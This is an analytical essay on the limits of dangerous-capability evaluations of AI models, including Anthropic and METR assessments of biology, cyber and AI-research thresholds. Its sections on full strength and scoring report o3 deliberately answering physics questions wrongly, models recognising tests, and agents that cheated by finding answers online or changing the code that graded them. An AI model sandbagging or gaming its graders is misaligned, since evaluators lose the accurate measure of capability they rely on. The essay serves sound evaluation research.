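Suppose three models attempt a sample of tasks, and a developer treats a success rate of 50% as dangerous. The last column shows how often each model would succeed in the situation the developer is worried about.

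| Model | Sampled tasks | Real situation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 85% |
| Y | 15% | 60% |
| Z | 5% | 20% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so Kendall's tau is 1. But all three models score below the threshold on the sampled tasks, and two of those classifications are wrong. This can happen when the sampled tasks are harder than the real ones for every model, or when testers give every model the same inadequate tools.

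Updating a test can also change how models rank without changing whether they pass its threshold. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. All four scores are more than twice the human experts' average of 0.221, which is Anthropic's threshold for notable performance.

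### Four premises

If an agent fails nearly all of a sample of hacking tasks, a developer might conclude that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack. Even if the sample is large enough to rule out bad luck, this conclusion needs four premises:

1. The tasks cover the capability.
2. The tasks are no harder than the real route to harm.
3. The agent was at full strength during the test.
4. The scores reflect what the agent did, without cheating or grading errors.

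If one of the four premises is false, the agent may still lack the capability, but its low score is much weaker evidence of that. Small doubts also add up, so a developer who is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 66% sure that all four are true, if the doubts are independent.

### Coverage

Anthropic tries to cover biological risk by testing different parts of weapon development in different ways. For known weapons, it ran three automated tests of Mythos 5.1: two long virology tasks, the image-based questions, and a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. For novel weapons, it used two tests of predicting or designing biological sequences. Experts and non-experts also worked with the model on harmful scenarios and rated how much it helped.

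The company does not think the automated tests are enough. The tests have time limits, and their designers choose them to bring out particular skills, so they may miss a general improvement that makes all biological research more productive. They may also miss difficulties that arise when people use a model in a real laboratory.

Researchers who check what other tests cover often find gaps. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) rated how well seven well-known benchmarks covered eight aspects of an agent's behaviour and surroundings. None meaningfully covered social context. Two partly covered operational constraints and two partly covered the severity of consequences, but neither aspect was a main target of any benchmark. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements about a small selection of benchmarks, most of which were never meant to test for severe harm.

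Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined research on whether humans could lose control of AI systems. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this, such as strategic deception and the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three questions:

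- Does it measure the property it claims to measure?
- Does it cover the full scope of that property?
- Would its findings hold in real use?

Each answer was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative, while a study needed mostly "reasonable" ratings to count as strong evidence. No study provided strong evidence that a property was present, and one provided strong evidence that situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was absent. The overall verdict, that loss of control is "weakly plausible", describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability.

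These grades combine coverage with the other two questions. The most widespread weakness was on the third, whether findings would hold in real use, where no study received a high rating. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't recreate the real conditions. The review includes systems only up to mid-2025 and favours influential studies, so it doesn't show how often a typical evaluation falls short. But it gives little support for treating the absence of strong evidence as evidence of safety. It includes only two studies of self-copying, and they had opposite results.

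### Difficulty compared with the real route

An agent can fail a test that is harder than the real route to harm and still be dangerous, just as someone who can't run a marathon may still be able to walk ten kilometres. Failure is most informative on tasks that are easier than the real route or a necessary part of it.

Anthropic describes its two sequence tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. If every route to a novel weapon requires a certain skill, failing a test of that skill would be strong evidence that a model hadn't crossed CB-2. Passing shows only that the model has that skill. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on the first test, which involved designing RNA sequences, and also passed the mark on the second. These results therefore did not support Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below CB-2. The company relied instead on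 weaknesses that experts had observed, such as a lack of novel ideas and poor strategic judgment.

Scoring below even the "low concern" level on the DNA screening test is weak evidence that a model is safe. To reach that level, a model had to meet all the criteria for each of ten pathogens, but a real attacker might need only one success. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen. The automatic grader can also reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, so passing isn't reliable evidence of danger either. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

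A task can also be harder for a model working alone than for a person using the model, because the person can supply what the model lacks. Anthropic commissioned an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others. Seven of the nine participants who gave ratings said that the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few to measure how much of the specialists' advantage remained, but the exercise suggests that generalists with a model can do work that neither could do alone.

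Real attacks can also be harder than tests, since targets have defenders and mistakes have consequences. Testers can reduce the gap by making tests longer and more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack in many stages. According to *How good is Mythos?*, one range has 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of them in the best of its ten attempts.

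A pass/fail score would count that attempt as a failure, although a person with some hacking skill might have been able to complete the other four steps. Counting completed steps also gives testers earlier warning, because the share of fully successful attempts can rise very quickly. If an agent has a 90% chance of success at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it completes the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the chain 52% of the time.

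### Full strength

Safeguards can lower a model's score on the tasks that matter most for measuring dangerous capabilities. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse some of the biology tasks, so several of its scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or performed below its ability.

The helpful-only version may also have been worse at scientific work than the final model. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses its experts observed, which were the main reason for the verdict on CB-2, were somewhat more pronounced in that version. Anthropic kept the verdict because similar weaknesses are easy to see in the final model, but acknowledges that the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

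Tests of an early version can also understate what the final model can do if the model is still improving. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the first version of Claude Mythos Preview it tested and the final one.

The resources an agent gets can matter as much as the version. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of misleadingly low or high scores. Adding missing tools often improved agents' performance by more than 10%. On cybersecurity tasks, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens an agent could use, over several orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase added 15 percentage points, an agent that scored 20% with a million tokens would score 50% with a hundred million. A determined attacker may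 be willing to pay for more tokens than the testers were.

Mythos 5.1 scored higher on every measure in a second version of the RNA test, in which Anthropic gave it more time and tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's earlier attempts. The improvement may have come from the reports or from the extra time and tokens, but either way a single unaided attempt had understated what the model could do.

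A model might also underperform on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too good a result would be penalised. Evidence that models recognise tests is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural audits. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure doesn't show that the model hides its abilities, because the audits examine conduct and Anthropic has published little about how the model's choices changed.

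### Scores earned as intended

Agents can score too high by cheating. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, copied a fix from a project's later history, or changed the code that graded them. If an agent scores low despite such opportunities, the argument that it lacks the capability becomes slightly stronger, since its honest score would have been even lower. Testers weaken this argument if they count runs with cheating as failures, because those runs don't show whether the agent could have solved the task without cheating.

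Grading errors can make a dangerous model look safer than it is. A scoring bug in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict grading on CORE-Bench caused a 17% underestimate for another model. On some benchmarks, problems using tools accounted for half or more of all failures. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined an airline customer-service test and found that errors and ambiguities in its tasks had caused a large underestimate of how often the leading agents succeed on all five attempts.

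Testers can check for most of these problems by reading the agents' logs, which takes far fewer resources than running new tests. They should read the failed runs especially closely before concluding that a capability is absent. An agent that gave up when it hit a broken tool gets the same score as one that misunderstood the problem, but only the misunderstanding is evidence about the agent's ability.

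### METR's evaluations of Claude Mythos

The argument from low scores also works only if the model scores low. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit without building more hard tasks.

METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success and information to focus on. METR's results and some information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. METR said it would need more time, tests and information to make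 a more confident assessment.

To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used only three tasks of its own, alongside Anthropic's results on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where a program can measure success. Mythos 5.1 did much better on it than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. It was still below expert level on the other two, which involved open-ended research and reasoning about conceptual arguments.

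METR's interpretation depends on the mix of tasks in real AI research. It suspects that researchers often get less feedback than agents do in a typical evaluation, and that each piece takes more resources to obtain, so researchers have to rely on judgment. If that is right, tests with automatic grading overstate how close a model is to automating research. METR also thought that Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks similar to the competition, which would be another reason not to generalise from its high score.

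METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on its performance in the same competition and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. From Fable 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, scores on these tasks again rose markedly while the verdict stayed the same, because the verdict depends mostly on skills that those scores don't measure.

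These assessments were short. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days, used five tasks, and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold for automated research remained even with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive internal data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI and reported seeing none. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3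 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. That range is too wide to settle whether the true figure is above or below two.

### Three ways to choose tasks

Testers can draw tasks from real use, choose the hardest or most harmful ones, or ask experts to build a complete project. Each method provides evidence for a different kind of claim.

| Tasks | What they can support | Main weakness | Main cost |
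|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | How often an agent succeeds or fails in ordinary use | Contains few dangerous cases and no future uses | Access to records of real work |
| Hardest or most harmful | That a capability exists, if the agent succeeds | The score is not a rate, and models outgrow the tasks | Building ever harder tasks |
| Expert-built, end to end | Whether a person or agent could complete a whole project | Few projects and few participants | Specialists' time |

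Representative samples work best when the threshold is about ordinary work. Anthropic built CoBench from real technical problems that its engineers had solved. The model is given the company's code, logs and messages from before the solution and has to find the cause. Anthropic reasons that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which is evidence that it could not replace them. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff thought it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so the scores may be better evidence that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold than of how the two models rank.

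Evaluators have no comparable supply of real weapons projects to sample from. Even where records exist, severe cases are rare. Qi and colleagues propose weighting scenarios either by how often they occur or by how much harm they could cause. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of routine situations and 50% of high-risk ones, and high-risk situations make up 1% of its use. Its average failure rate in use is about 1.5%, but giving both kinds of situation equal weight raises the average to 25.5%. Equal weighting makes the high-risk failures easier to notice, but 25.5% is not an estimate of how often the agent will fail in use.

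Deliberately hard or harmful tasks are much better at showing that a capability exists. ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build a working attack. An automatic checker awards up to 16 flags for progress, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker wants. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 flags.

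A full success is direct evidence that the model can exploit that flaw, however unusual the flaw is, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed against other software. Failures are also some evidence of a model's limits, because the patch shows the model where to look, and an attacker searching for an unknown flaw would have no patch. Anthropic also runs a version in which the test software prompts the model to keep trying, so that stopping early isn't mistaken for inability.

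**End-to-end tests with people** most directly measure what most thresholds are about, but each test covers very little. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot by METR (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make one program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison on that task. The speed-up could be quite different on another task, and testing each additional task would require another set of eight-hour sessions.

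It can also be hard to tell from the results whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of biology exercises in which most participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold, but asks what result would have put it above.

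### The case for cautious thresholds

Developers can avoid some of these problems by adding safeguards well before a capability becomes dangerous. Suppose a model is dangerous once it succeeds at half of realistic attempts, and the developer adds safeguards as soon as it passes 10% of the test tasks. The test could then understate the model's success rate by a factor of up to five and the safeguards would still be added in time, so the test distribution doesn't need to match reality closely.

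Anthropic applies this reasoning to CB-1. It is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic assumes that it has and applies the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic also restricts the model's help with some biology research, although it judges the model to be below CB-2. Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are in place. METR's review illustrates the benefit of a margin, since METR and Anthropic could disagree about the early-warning threshold while agreeing that the risk was low.

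Safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cyber tasks on Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same model, and acknowledges that its filters will block some harmless requests as a result. Developers lose much more if crossing a threshold means withholding a model or pausing development, so they have more reason to argue that a model is still below the threshold.

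A margin also protects only against errors smaller than the margin. If the test omits the tasks at which a model is dangerous, the model's score can stay at zero, below any trigger. On tasks with many steps, a model's score can cross the whole margin in a single release. In the earlier calculation, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% raised the success rate on the whole task from 3% to 52%, from well below a 10% trigger to above the danger level.

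Finally, developers have to act when a model reaches the trigger. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the effect on simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt that the model had the capability, but a cautious threshold is supposed to apply while such doubts remain. If developers can set aside a positive result because the tasks were unrealistic, they again need a test realistic enough to establish whether the model has the capability.
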